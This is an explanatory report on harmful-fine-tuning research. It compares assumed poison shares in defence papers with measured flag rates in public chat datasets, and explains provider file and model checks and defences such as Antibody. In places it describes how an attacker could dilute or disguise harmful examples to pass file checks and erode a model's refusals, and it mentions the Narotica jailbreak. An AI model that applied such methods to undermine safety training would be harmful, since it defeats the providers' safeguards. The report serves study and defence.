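# How much harmful data realistically appears in user-submitted fine-tuning sets

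## What a fine-tuning service receives and how harmful content is counted

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained language model on a smaller set of examples for a particular use. A retailer might fine-tune a model on a few hundred of its customer-service conversations so that the model learns the company's tone. A software firm might use pairs of questions in plain language and the database queries that answer them. Several large technology companies sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads a file of examples, and the provider trains one of its models on the file and hosts the result for the customer to use.

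A fine-tuning service trains models on files its customers submit. If some of the examples show a model explaining how to commit a crime, training on them pushes the model towards giving such explanations, and the provider may end up hosting a less safe model than the one it started with. Researchers who study this risk mostly build the harmful files themselves by mixing a fixed share of harmful examples, often around a tenth, into a clean dataset. Customers' files are private, so it is hard to know whether they contain anything like that share. The measured share also depends a good deal on what counts as harmful and what the harmful count is divided by.

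### From upload to hosted model

In supervised fine-tuning, the basic form, each example pairs a prompt with the answer the customer wants. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses, to make similar answers more likely. Microsoft recommends fine-tuning for small, high-quality datasets of hundreds to a few thousand prompt–response pairs. Customers use fine-tuning to set a tone, get output in a fixed format, make a model call software tools more reliably, or transfer a large model's skills to a smaller, cheaper one.

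Providers train a model to refuse dangerous requests before customers upload any data. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025), a toolkit for comparing defences against harmful fine-tuning, describes the usual commercial sequence. The provider first trains the raw model on examples of good answers, then applies reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. The provider then trains the model on the customer's file in a second, much lighter pass, typically with a method such as LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The provider does not repeat the expensive feedback stage after this pass, so it relies on the model still refusing dangerous requests after training on the customer's data.

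OpenAI asks for a text file with one complete example per line, each a short conversation. The customer uploads it, names the base model and the training method, and starts a job. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4o was the best model its customers could tune, gives the clearest account of what happens next. Before training, a file check scans the examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds material above a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. After training, a model check simulates conversations with the finished model and looks for harmful replies. If there are too many, Microsoft doesn't make the model available or charge for the run. OpenAI also runs a model check, across 13 categories with a pass threshold for each, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning*. Models that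 pass are hosted, and the customer can send them requests like any other model.

A file can pass the file check, which covers the submitted text, and still produce a model that fails the model check, which covers behaviour after training. This is one reason to be careful about judging a file's danger by its contents.

### Shares, counts and small files

Let n be the number of examples in the file and h the number of harmful ones, the harmful count. The harmful share is then

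p = h / n

and papers often give it as the "poison ratio" or "harmful ratio". An example is harmful if the model's answer in it complies with a request it should refuse, or gives dangerous content. It is the answer that matters. A dangerous question followed by a polite refusal adds one to n and nothing to h, although a crude filter might well object to the question.

Hossain and colleagues cap three of their datasets (film-review sentiment, news topics and school mathematics) at 5,000 examples, as many earlier papers did, and two others at 1,000. In a file of 5,000, a harmful share of 10% is 500 examples, a share of 1% is 50, and a single harmful example is 0.02% of the file. The contaminated datasets in their experiments have harmful shares of 5% and 30%, which at 5,000 examples would be 250 and 1,500 harmful answers.

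Customers may be working with far less. OpenAI accepts files with as few as 10 examples, reports seeing improvements with 50 to 100, and advises customers to start with 50 well-crafted ones. At that size the percentages behave quite differently:

| File size (n) | Share if one example is harmful | Harmful examples at p = 1% | Harmful examples at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | impossible | 1 |
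| 50 | 2% | impossible | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 100 |
| 5,000 | 0.02% | 50 | 500 |
| 50,098 | 0.002% | about 501 | about 5,010 |

The last row is the size of Alpaca, a general instruction dataset that Hossain and colleagues leave uncapped. The percentage of harmful examples in a file means very little without the file's size, n. A customer who follows OpenAI's advice to start with 50 examples and accidentally includes one harmful one has a file with p = 2%. In a file of ten examples, the minimum, the same mistake gives p = 10%, which looks severe in a research paper. But a research paper's 10% can represent 500 harmful examples, ten times as many as all the examples in the recommended starter file.

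It is also hard to infer the harmful share of any one small file from a general rate of contamination. Suppose a company draws its examples at random from a store of old conversations in which one in a thousand is harmful. The chance that a file of n examples contains at least one harmful conversation is 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ, which is about 4.9% for n = 50 and 99.3% for n = 5,000. About 95% of the 50-example files would therefore be clean, and the rest would have a harmful share of at least 2%, twenty times the rate in the store. Nearly all the 5,000-example files would contain some harmful content, at shares close to 0.1%. Neither an average over many customers' files nor the proportion of files with any harmful content would show this difference. Real contamination probably comes in clusters, for instance from one abusive user, which would make the small files vary even more.

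The harmful share also depends on whether a researcher adds harmful examples to a clean file or replaces clean examples with them. Adding 500 harmful examples to a clean file of 5,000 gives 5,500 examples and a harmful share of 9.1%, whereas replacing 500 gives 10%. The difference is slight here but grows with the share.

Another is length, since p counts examples regardless of how long they are. In a sentiment dataset, the correct answer may be a single word, "positive" or "negative". If 50 of the 5,000 answers in such a file are harmful and 200 words long, the harmful share is 1%, but those 50 answers make up about two thirds of the answer text. Depending on how the training method weights long answers against short ones, they could affect the model much more than the 1% suggests. In a file of long legal summaries, the same 50 answers would be a very small share of the text.

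Third, training usually passes over the file more than once, and each pass is called an epoch. The harmful count h is the number of harmful lines in the file, so it stays at 50 whether training runs for one epoch or five. Two experiments with identical n, h and p can therefore differ in how many times the model is trained on the harmful lines.

These definitions assume supervised fine-tuning, where the file contains the answers. They fit other methods less well. In direct preference optimization, the customer supplies a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, so a harmful answer does damage if it is marked as preferred but may help make the model safer if it is marked as rejected. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers and a grader set up by the customer scores them. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, presents this as a way to work from a small set of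 prompts instead of a large training dataset. Such an upload may contain no answers, so the harmful share computed from the file would be zero even if the customer wrote a grader that rewards dangerous answers.

### What kind of problem, and who put it there

Some problem data is openly harmful. For example, a line might pair a question about how to shoplift with an answer that explains how. OpenAI uses this request to illustrate its "illicit" category. Anyone reading the line can see the problem, and a moderation classifier, a model that labels text as harmful or not by category, has a reasonable chance of catching it. Most research on contaminated fine-tuning files uses this sort of data. Hossain and colleagues, for instance, take their harmful examples from BeaverTails, a public collection that lets them inject harm at whatever rate they choose.

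Other examples contain answers that are subtly wrong or unsafe, such as code that works but has a security hole, or medical advice that recommends twice the safe dose in a calm, professional tone. A filter built to look for violence or hate would not flag the wording, and it may take a specialist to notice the fault. If the content is dangerous, the example belongs in h, but whoever does the counting may miss it. The measured harmful count for a file of medical or technical answers could therefore be well below the true one. An ordinary error, such as a wrong date in a history answer, makes the model worse at its job but does not make the example harmful in the sense used here.

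Some examples contain nothing harmful but still weaken a model's refusals as a side effect of training. Hossain and colleagues list this effect among the known threats. A file made up of such examples has h = 0 and p = 0 however much it weakens refusals, so counting harmful examples cannot reveal the problem.

How the data was collected also affects what n and h are likely to be. Harmful examples can get in by accident. OpenAI suggests building a training file from historical, expert or logged data, and Microsoft suggests collecting a large model's production traffic to train a smaller one. Both are sensible ways to get realistic examples, but a log of real conversations contains whatever people typed and whatever the system replied, including any dangerous answers. The harmful share of such a file is unintended and depends on how the company's users behave, how often the older system failed,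 and how much cleaning someone did before the upload.

A deliberate attacker chooses both how many harmful examples to include and how many clean ones. Fifty harmful examples make up 10% of a file of 500. Adding 4,500 clean examples lowers that share to 1% and costs little beyond the price of training on them. The attacker can therefore adjust the harmful share within whatever limits the provider's checks impose, so typical uploads don't show what share to expect from an attack.

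The remaining possibility is that a third party contaminated data that an honest customer then reused. Someone might plant bad examples in a public dataset, or provoke a company's chatbot into bad answers in the hope that the company will later train on its logs. The third party controls what goes into the source but not how much of it reaches the final file, because the customer may take all of the dataset, take a tenth of it, or filter it first. The provider receives the upload from an account with an innocent purpose and, very likely, a clean history. Hossain and colleagues describe motives ranging from accidental contamination to deliberate attempts to break the service's safeguards. Third-party contamination falls between the two, because the person who intended it is not the one who uploaded the data.

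Any of the three kinds of data can arrive by any of the three routes. Published experiments cover some of these combinations much more thoroughly than others. We can learn little about subtly wrong answers that arrived by accident from a figure for openly harmful answers that an attacker inserted.

### Who offers fine-tuning in late 2026

OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose guidance on file sizes appears above, is about to close. OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning in August 2023, with GPT-3.5, and later said that thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting organizations that had never run a fine-tuning job. On July 2, it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers lose the ability to create jobs on January 6, 2027, according to OpenAI's published timeline. Models they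 have already tuned keep running until OpenAI retires the base model, which for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions happens on January 14, 2027. A customer who started a job on one of those models on the last permitted day could use the result for about a week, unless they had a special arrangement for dedicated capacity.

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud and is keeping some of them tunable for longer. It reported that hundreds of customers had run trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) through fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on its Foundry blog. Microsoft has since postponed the end dates again. Under its mid-2026 schedule, existing customers can keep training GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini until at least April 2027, while training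 for everyone else was to end when the base models retired in October 2026. Microsoft also offers reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, with restricted access, and supervised fine-tuning of open models. It gives the example of CoStar Group, which tuned the small Ministral 3B to run the home search on its property site.

The other large cloud providers are expanding their fine-tuning services. Amazon's customers can tune its Nova models, including Nova 2 Lite (AWS, *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*). They can also tune a growing list of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Amazon added NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano to that list in June 2026 (AWS, *SageMaker AI now supports serverless fine-tuning for NVIDIA Nemotron models*, 2026). Google offers supervised fine-tuning of its Gemini models and the open Gemma 4 family on customers' datasets. In September 2026 it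 added a preview of reinforcement fine-tuning for Gemini to its web console (Google Cloud, *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, 2026).

Thinking Machines, which former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati founded in 2025, has made model customization its main business. SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025) reports that its service, Tinker, opened to everyone in December 2025. Thinking Machines' *Model Lineup* lists open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen series, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Moonshot. Some are base models, intended for research or for customers who will do all the later training themselves. Base models have not had the usual refusal training, so a harmful training file has little to undo. In July 2026 the company added its own model, Inkling, and published the full weights at the same time, according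 to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

The move towards open-weight models gives attackers less reason to target a fine-tuning service. Someone who wants a version of Qwen or Inkling without refusals can download the weights and train them on rented hardware, with no file check. Hiding harmful examples in an upload makes more sense against models whose weights the provider does not release, such as Gemini, Nova and the GPT models that Microsoft still tunes. On any of these services, customers can also upload harmful data by accident or by reusing contaminated data.

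## The view that high assumed shares are a fair stress test

Most researchers who test defences against harmful fine-tuning make at least 10% of each test file harmful. The usual justification is that this is a stress test. If a model stays safe when one training example in ten is harmful, it should also stay safe with whatever an honest customer uploads by mistake. The argument works fairly well for safety, but less well for choosing between defences or judging their drawbacks.

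### What the papers assume

The usual test file has 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025), *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) and *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) all use this default. They mix harmful question-and-answer pairs into an ordinary task, such as classifying film reviews or solving school mathematics problems. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) has the same default.

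Other papers assume higher shares of harmful data. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses 20%, *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) uses 50%, and *GradShield* (2026) tests shares from 10% to 90%. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) uses an attack set of 500 harmful examples with no ordinary data.

| Source | n | Main p | Implied h | Harmful examples from | Safety measure |
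|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Targeted Vaccine* | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | Public dataset by Ji and colleagues | Share of harmful replies |
| Yi and colleagues | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | Enriched BeaverTails | Share of 1,000 replies that Llama Guard 3 flags |
| Hu and colleagues | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | BeaverTails | Share of 1,000 replies that the BeaverTails classifier flags |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | Enriched BeaverTails | Share of replies that the BeaverTails classifier flags |
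| Nguyen and colleagues | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | Enriched BeaverTails | Share of 699 replies that the BeaverTails classifier flags |
| *GradShield* | 1,000 | 10–90% | 100–900 | LATharm | Attack success rate and harmful score |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | BeaverTails | Replies to 700 held-out harmful prompts |
| Akram and colleagues | 500 | 100% | 500 | BeaverTails | OpenAI moderation score and refusal rate on 10 prompts |

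Most of these researchers send harmful requests to the fine-tuned model and use a moderation classifier to flag harmful replies. The harmful score is the percentage of replies flagged, so lower is better.

Several of them also vary p around the default, but the lowest value above zero is usually 5%, or 50 harmful examples in 1,000. Some papers now call shares of this size low. Hossain and colleagues call 5% low and 30% high, while *GradShield* describes both 10% and 30% as low. Hu and colleagues object that earlier evaluations covered only low ratios, and add tests from 30% to 100%. A file with ten harmful examples in 1,000, or 1%, would fall below all these ranges.

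### Where the 10% figure came from

The format dates from early 2024. Qi and colleagues had shown in 2023 that a few harmful examples could undo a model's safety training. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) turned this into a general set-up, in which a share p of the customer's file comes from a harmful source and the rest from an ordinary task, which let experimenters vary the harmful share like any other setting. Huang, Hu and Liu found that a larger share made the model more harmful but hardly changed its accuracy on the customer's task, so a provider who looked only at task accuracy would miss the problem.

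By October 2024 the standard share of harmful data was 10%. *Targeted Vaccine*, which adapts the Vaccine defence to protect selected layers of the model, gives p = 0.1 and n = 1,000 simply as defaults and takes its prompt templates from Huang's earlier work. Later researchers kept the set-up so that their results would be comparable. Hu and colleagues, for instance, say that theirs mainly follows Vaccine and Booster, another defence that Huang helped to develop.

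Many of the papers also have authors in common. Tiansheng Huang, the first author of *Vaccine*, is also an author of *Targeted Vaccine*, *SafeGrad* and *Surgery*. Four of the papers in the table use 10%, but this is weak evidence that 10% is realistic, because they largely come from one research tradition reusing its own test.

### The case for a strong dose

Some defences have to be in place before the provider has seen any customer data, because the provider trains a sturdier model once and then offers it to everyone. Akram and colleagues therefore define the goal as keeping the model safe over a range of p that the provider doesn't know in advance. A defence that worked only at p = 1% would be risky, because the next customer's file could have a higher p.

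Attackers can choose the harmful share p, no matter how clean the average upload is. Hu and colleagues assume that the attacker also controls the content of the harmful data and doesn't need to know the model's internals.

Tests at high shares also reveal weaknesses that don't appear at low ones. Yi and colleagues tested SafeInstr, which mixes some safe refusals into the customer's file. At p = 5% it had the lowest harmful score of any method they tried, 3.1%, so a test at that share alone would have favored it. At 25% its score was 37.5%. The score for Lisa, which alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety data, rose from 13.1% to 44.5% between the same two shares.

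Their explanation is that harmful examples push the model's weights in the opposite direction from safety training. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is positive when two directions broadly agree and negative when they conflict. It was 0.02 for a clean file, −0.05 when a quarter of the examples were harmful, and −0.16 when all of them were. Their defence, SafeGrad, removes the conflicting part of each update, and its harmful score stayed between 3.3% and 4.4% as the share of harmful examples rose from 5% to 25%.

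Hu and colleagues found an even sharper contrast at higher shares. Booster, which simulates harmful training in advance and makes the model less sensitive to it, scored 8.3% at a 10% share and 77.2% at 50%. Their own method, which learns to give suspicious examples less weight, scored 1.2% at both.

The last argument is that a common setting lets researchers check one another's work. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of defence, reran a published Targeted Vaccine result at p = 10% to confirm that the new code behaves like the original. The field could use more shared settings, since Hossain and colleagues looked at 24 recent defences and found that more than 60% had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other defence used.

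But using the same p doesn't by itself make results comparable, because the base model, the customer's task, the number of epochs and the classifier also affect them. At p = 10%, a model fine-tuned with no defence had a harmful score of 14.8% in one of Hu and colleagues' tests, 27.6% in Liu and colleagues' main test, 51.0% in Yi and colleagues' and 68.7% in *Safety Anchor* (2026). With SafeGrad, the harmful score was 3.9% in its inventors' main test and 18.5% when Liu and colleagues ran it on a different model and task.

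### How one defence works

Antibody, a defence developed by Nguyen and colleagues, changes both the provider's original safety training and the later fine-tuning on the customer's file. The provider needs two datasets of its own, one pairing harmful requests with refusals and the other pairing them with compliant answers.

In safety training, the provider adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce a sum of three losses:

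L_align(θ) + λₜ L_sharp(θ) + λ_refusal L_refusal(θ_pert)

A loss measures how far the model is from giving the desired answers. L_align is the ordinary part, and it falls as the model learns to refuse. The second term makes the refusals harder to undo:

L_sharp(θ) = L_harm(θ) − min L_harm(φ), over all weights φ within distance ρ of θ

L_harm is the loss on the compliant answers. It is high in a safe model, which assigns such answers low probability. L_sharp measures how far a small change in the weights could lower L_harm. When L_sharp is large, a little harmful training would have a large effect. By reducing L_sharp, the provider moves the model to a region where L_harm is nearly flat, so harmful examples in a customer's file have only a weak effect on the weights. The multiplier λₜ is zero when ordinary refusal training is already flattening the region fast enough, and positive otherwise.

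For the third term, the provider simulates a harmful training step, which gives the shifted weights θ_pert, and trains the model to refuse even after that step.

When the customer's file arrives, Antibody gives each example a weight. Training handles examples in small batches, 16 at a time in most of these experiments. For a request xᵢ with the customer's answer yᵢ, Antibody compares the probability π that the model gives this answer with the probability it gives a stock refusal yᵣ:

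rᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / π(yᵣ | xᵢ)]

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ)

The sum runs over the batch, and τ sets how strongly the weights react to differences in score. A safe model thinks a refusal more likely than a harmful answer, so harmful examples get low scores and small weights. The training step is then

θ ← θ − (η/L) Σᵢ wᵢ ∇ℓᵢ

where η is the step size, L the length of the answers and ∇ℓᵢ the direction of change that example i calls for. Ordinary fine-tuning would give all 16 examples the same weight, 6.25%. Suppose instead that τ = 1, that 15 ordinary examples score 2 and that one harmful example scores −2. The harmful example then gets about 0.12% of the weight.

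The scheme's weak point is that it relies on the model's own judgement. If the model starts to drift towards harmful answers, those answers score higher and get more weight, which causes more drift. The simulated harmful step in safety training is meant to prevent this. Nguyen and colleagues added the parts one at a time, at p = 20% on school mathematics. The harmful score fell from 23.9% with no defence to 13.0% with the flattening term, 4.4% with the example weights as well, and 1.2% with the complete method.

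### Results from clean data upwards

The table gives harmful scores at each p, in percent, for Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of school mathematics. The last column is the share of mathematics problems the model solved after training on a clean file.

| Method | p = 0 | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | Accuracy at p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.05 | 10.68 | 15.59 | 19.06 | 23.94 | 27.85 | 12.23 |
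| Vaccine | 1.29 | 7.15 | 13.07 | 19.55 | 23.60 | 29.33 | 12.27 |
| Lisa | 0.95 | 3.05 | 3.82 | 4.62 | 5.86 | 8.16 | 9.97 |
| Booster | 1.38 | 1.76 | 2.91 | 5.10 | 9.06 | 13.49 | 16.53 |
| Antibody | 0.95 | 1.14 | 0.95 | 1.14 | 1.24 | 1.29 | 15.83 |

Out of 699 test requests, Antibody gave about seven harmful replies after clean training and nine when 25% of the training data was harmful. The undefended model went from about 14 to 195. The method that holds up best at 25% also does well at every lower share, which is how a stress test should work.

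The result depends on the task, though. On a set of open-ended instructions, with 700 examples and p = 20%, Antibody's harmful score was 24.2%, better than the 39.5% with no defence but much worse than Lisa's 11.4%. Nguyen and colleagues trained on this set for 100 epochs instead of 20, which may be part of the reason.

### Whether rankings hold at 1%

None of the comparisons across p described here includes a result between p = 0 (a clean file) and p = 5%, so they can't show directly how the defences rank at 1%. The results on either side of that gap suggest that the ranking would often change.

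In the table above, Booster beats Lisa at 5% and 10% harmful data and loses to it from 15% upwards. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Booster had the worst harmful score of six methods on clean data, 1.9%, but the second best at every share from 5% to 20%. Among the seven defences Liu and colleagues compared, SPARD, which selects safety data to train on alongside the customer's file, fell from third on clean data to last at 5%, as its harmful score rose from 12.4% to 19.9%. AsFT, which limits how far the model can move from its original safe state, went from last to third. Gaps of a point or two are hard to trust, because Liu and colleagues' undefended model was slightly less harmful at 15% than at 10%, but SPARD's jump is too large to dismiss as noise.

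The ranking of methods in *Safety Anchor* is more stable, and the top three of six keep their places from 5% to 30% harmful data. But its undefended model already has a harmful score of 66.5% at 5%, which rises only to 70.5% at 30%. Most of the damage evidently occurs below 5%, the lowest contaminated share tested. Antibody's experiments show a milder version of this pattern. The undefended score rises by 8.6 points between clean data and 5%, then by 3.5 to 4.9 points for each further 5%. The harmful share therefore seems to matter most in the range that researchers skip.

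A practical reason to test with a high share of harmful data is that it makes the differences between methods large enough to measure. On clean data, Hu and colleagues' six methods all had harmful-reply rates between 0.9% and 1.9%, and a rerun could easily change their order. Telling a true rate of 1% from one of 2% takes roughly 2,300 test requests per model, at a 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most of these test sets have 700 to 1,000 requests.

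A good result at a high share doesn't guarantee safety at a low one either. Hossain and colleagues found that Lisa resisted contamination best at p = 30%. But after training on clean data, it had the highest attack success rates of the methods they compared, up to 39%, while Vaccine and ordinary fine-tuning ranged from 12% to 25%. Their measure counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, so it probably overstates the danger. Still, a provider that chose Lisa for its performance at 30% might make the model less safe for customers with clean files.

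### What the defences cost on clean data

A provider that adopts one of these defences would normally apply it to every job, since it doesn't know which files are contaminated. If most files are clean or nearly so, most customers will experience the defence's drawbacks on clean data. Testing with the default 10% harmful share can hide those drawbacks.

AsFT is the clearest case. When Liu and colleagues trained on clean mathematics data, the undefended model solved 67.2% of the test problems and the model with AsFT solved 50.5%. At the default setting of p = 10%, the undefended model solved 64.7% and the model with AsFT solved 68.2%. A reader who saw only the default setting would conclude that AsFT slightly improves accuracy, but a customer with a clean file would have lost almost 17 points. On clean data, DSS, which tries to stop the model learning from harmful passages, lowered accuracy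 by 7.4 points, and SafeGrad lowered it by 4.7. Surgery and Lisa both did slightly better than the undefended model.

Hu and colleagues' undefended film-review classifier was more accurate after training on a file that was one-tenth harmful (93.1%) than after training on a clean one (81.5%). They suggest that safety training had made the model rigid, and that the harmful examples loosened it enough to learn the task. Whatever the cause, accuracy after training on a contaminated file can be a poor guide to accuracy after training on a clean one.

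Antibody appears to do well on this measure. In the table above, the model trained with it solved 15.8% of the mathematics problems after clean training, against 12.2% with no defence. But its formula gives some reason for caution. At p = 20%, about 97% of 16-example batches contain a harmful example to suppress. At 1%, about 85% contain none, and the weights then only favour ordinary examples whose answers the model already gives a high probability. If a customer is teaching the model an unusual format or unfamiliar facts, the most useful examples might therefore count least, and school mathematics is not a good test of that.

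Defences also add computing time. In Liu and colleagues' timings, an ordinary fine-tuning run took 0.19 hours. With a defence added, the run took 0.24 hours for Surgery, 0.42 for Lisa and 1.47 for SafeGrad, which is nearly eight times as long as with no defence. That may be reasonable when it stops an attack, but it is a lot of extra time for a clean file.

### The reasons given for p

These researchers give experimental reasons for their choice of p, and none bases it on a count of harmful examples in real uploads. Entesari and Fazlyab chose 50% to expose the defences to a strong attack. Yi and colleagues say their higher shares represent a more determined adversary. Nguyen and colleagues follow earlier set-ups, as do Hu and colleagues.

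We can justify assuming a high share of harmful data in a deliberate attack without surveying customers, but only if the file would get as far as training. Liu and colleagues assume that the provider can't separate the harmful examples from the rest, and Huang and colleagues thought it almost impossible to filter out all of them. But a file check is most likely to catch openly harmful examples like those in BeaverTails, so an attacker has good reason to send fewer of them or disguise them. A file with 10% of its examples from BeaverTails is a severe test of the training method, but it probably doesn't look much like what a competent attacker would upload.

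The mismatch is greater when harmful data is added by accident. Nguyen and colleagues write that customers may add harmful data intentionally or unintentionally, and that it is typically a small fraction of the file, but by default they make one example in five harmful. Hossain and colleagues also consider accidents, but they test no harmful share between zero and 5%.

Akram and colleagues acknowledge that their attack file is entirely harmful, although small harmful fractions motivate their threat model, and they say future work should use mixed files with varying harmful shares. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) distinguishes accidental contamination from deliberate attack more carefully than most papers. One of the defences it examines freezes part of the model during fine-tuning, and the paper presents that defence's results on mixed data as evidence only about accidental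 contamination, not about an attacker who sets the harmful share.

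## The view that ordinary data is far cleaner

Most customers of a fine-tuning service are not attacking anyone, so their files ought to be much cleaner than researchers' test sets. Nobody outside the providers can check this directly, but researchers have run moderation classifiers over many public datasets that were written or collected for ordinary reasons. The classifiers usually flag between 0.02% and 6% of the answers, while researchers who study defences tend to assume that 10% or more are harmful.

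The real gap may be wider, because many flagged answers are rude or explicit but not dangerous. But classifiers also miss a lot of harmful content, and 10% would be far too low for a few kinds of file submitted in good faith.

### Flag rates in public datasets

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) provide the most useful comparison in *WildChat*. They gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chatbots in exchange for permission to publish their conversations, and collected about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. They then ran OpenAI's moderation classifier on these and five other datasets. The last column of the table converts each flag rate into the expected number of flagged rows in a 5,000-row file, assuming one answer per row and rows drawn at random.

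| Dataset | What it contains | Answers flagged | Flagged answers in 5,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Instructions generated by a model | 0.02% | 1 |
| Dolly | Instructions written by experts | 0.04% | 2 |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share | 0.28% | 14 |
| Open Assistant | Crowdsourced conversations | 0.45% | 23 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Logs from a free site offering 25 models | 4.12% | 206 |
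| WildChat | Logs from the free GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chatbots | 5.18% | 259 |

At the default research setting of p = 10%, the same file would contain 500 harmful examples. The four cleaner datasets have between 1 and 23 flagged answers, and even the raw logs have only about 250.

The figures at the top of the table represent only about ten flagged answers in Alpaca (0.02% of roughly 52,000 examples) and about six in Dolly. The LMSYS figure is less certain because Zhao and colleagues checked a random sample of only 1,000 examples. If we treat these as independent answers, sampling error alone gives a range of about 2.9% to 5.4%, or 145 to 270 rows in a file of 5,000.

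### Why chat logs are dirtier

People who write instruction datasets work from a list of tasks and have little reason to include requests for pornography or weapons, while people using a free chatbot ask for whatever they like. WildChat's users didn't need an account, and links to the service circulated on Reddit. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this anonymity attracted people who wanted conversations they would avoid on a site that identified them.

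Some of these users used a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals. One popular jailbreak, Narotica, instructs the model to write sexually explicit stories. It appears 3,903 times in WildChat, from only 211 users, and produced a flagged answer 62% of the time. A company with a few such users could have hundreds of flagged answers in its logs, while a similar company without them has almost none.

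The model that answers matters at least as much as the people who ask. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, published a million conversations from a website where visitors could talk to 25 different models. They counted how many conversations with each model contained a flagged request and how many contained a flagged answer:

| Model | Conversations | With a flagged request | With a flagged answer | Share with a flagged answer | In 5,000 rows |
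|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 7,083 | 6,721 | 21.6% | 1,080 |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 3,043 | 2,112 | 3.4% | 169 |
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 15,925 | 13,463 | 2.7% | 137 |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 368 | 109 | 1.5% | 75 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7,578 | 175 | 94 | 1.2% | 62 |
| Claude 2 | 2,241 | 78 | 18 | 0.8% | 40 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 831 | 53 | 0.2% | 9 |

Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-13B-chat received flagged requests in 3.2% and 2.8% of conversations, but Vicuna-13B, which had no safety training, gave flagged answers about 15 times as often. A log from a model that reliably refuses will contain many dangerous questions but very few harmful examples. Vicuna-33B is an outlier that gave flagged answers in more than one conversation in five. A handful of people may be responsible for that rate, because the counts include repeated prompts and Zheng and colleagues think scripts submitted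 some of the site's traffic in batches.

WildChat's answers also became cleaner over time. In April and May 2023, the classifier flagged the chatbot's answers more often than the users' messages, but the rate for answers fell sharply after OpenAI updated its models that June and kept falling. Most of the data in both tables comes from 2023 and early 2024, so a company logging a newer model's answers today would probably collect fewer harmful ones.

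More recently, *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that people had published through the "share" links of five commercial chatbots. OpenAI's classifier flagged 3.2% of the answers overall: 1.8% for Perplexity, 2.9% for ChatGPT, 3.1% for Claude, 3.7% for Gemini and 6.3% for Grok. At those rates, a file of 5,000 answers would contain 90 flagged answers if they all came from Perplexity and 315 if they all came from Grok. On all five platforms, users who wrote more toxic messages also tended to get more toxic answers.

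Yan and colleagues put the differences down to how each product is designed and used. Perplexity is mostly a search tool, and people searching for facts have less reason to provoke it. The ranking isn't very reliable, though, because it changes with the classifier. With Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, Claude had the highest rate (6.4%) and Grok the second highest (3.7%). Only 946 of the conversations were with Claude, so a few unusual ones could have shifted its rate.

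In ShareChat, the classifier flagged at least one answer in 5.8% of conversations, so a training file with 5,000 whole conversations as rows would have 290 flagged rows. The average conversation has 4.62 answers. If flagged answers were spread randomly across conversations of that length, about 14% of conversations would contain at least one. Flagged answers evidently cluster, partly because some conversations run to hundreds of turns, and this makes their number vary even more between small files.

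### Training mixtures

Developers who build assistants from raw models often use large public mixtures of instructions, and a fine-tuning customer might well take a sample from one. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, checked two of the best known with Llama Guard 2, Meta's moderation classifier, which flagged 2.6% of Tulu and 0.9% of SmolTalk. At those rates, a 5,000-row sample from Tulu would contain about 130 flagged rows, and one from SmolTalk about 45.

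Tulu's higher rate is probably due largely to its mix of sources. About 10% of it comes from WildChat, and another 12% is safety data, which contains many requests that the model is taught to refuse and that a classifier may flag. More than half of SmolTalk, by contrast, is general conversation, much of it model-generated.

Djuhera and colleagues looked at what Llama Guard 2 had flagged and found mostly harmless material. Their examples include ordinary medical advice from Tulu and a request from SmolTalk for help programming a casino-style game, which the classifier labeled as non-violent crime. They concluded that the classifier was oversensitive, so the harmful share of both mixtures is probably well below the flag rate.

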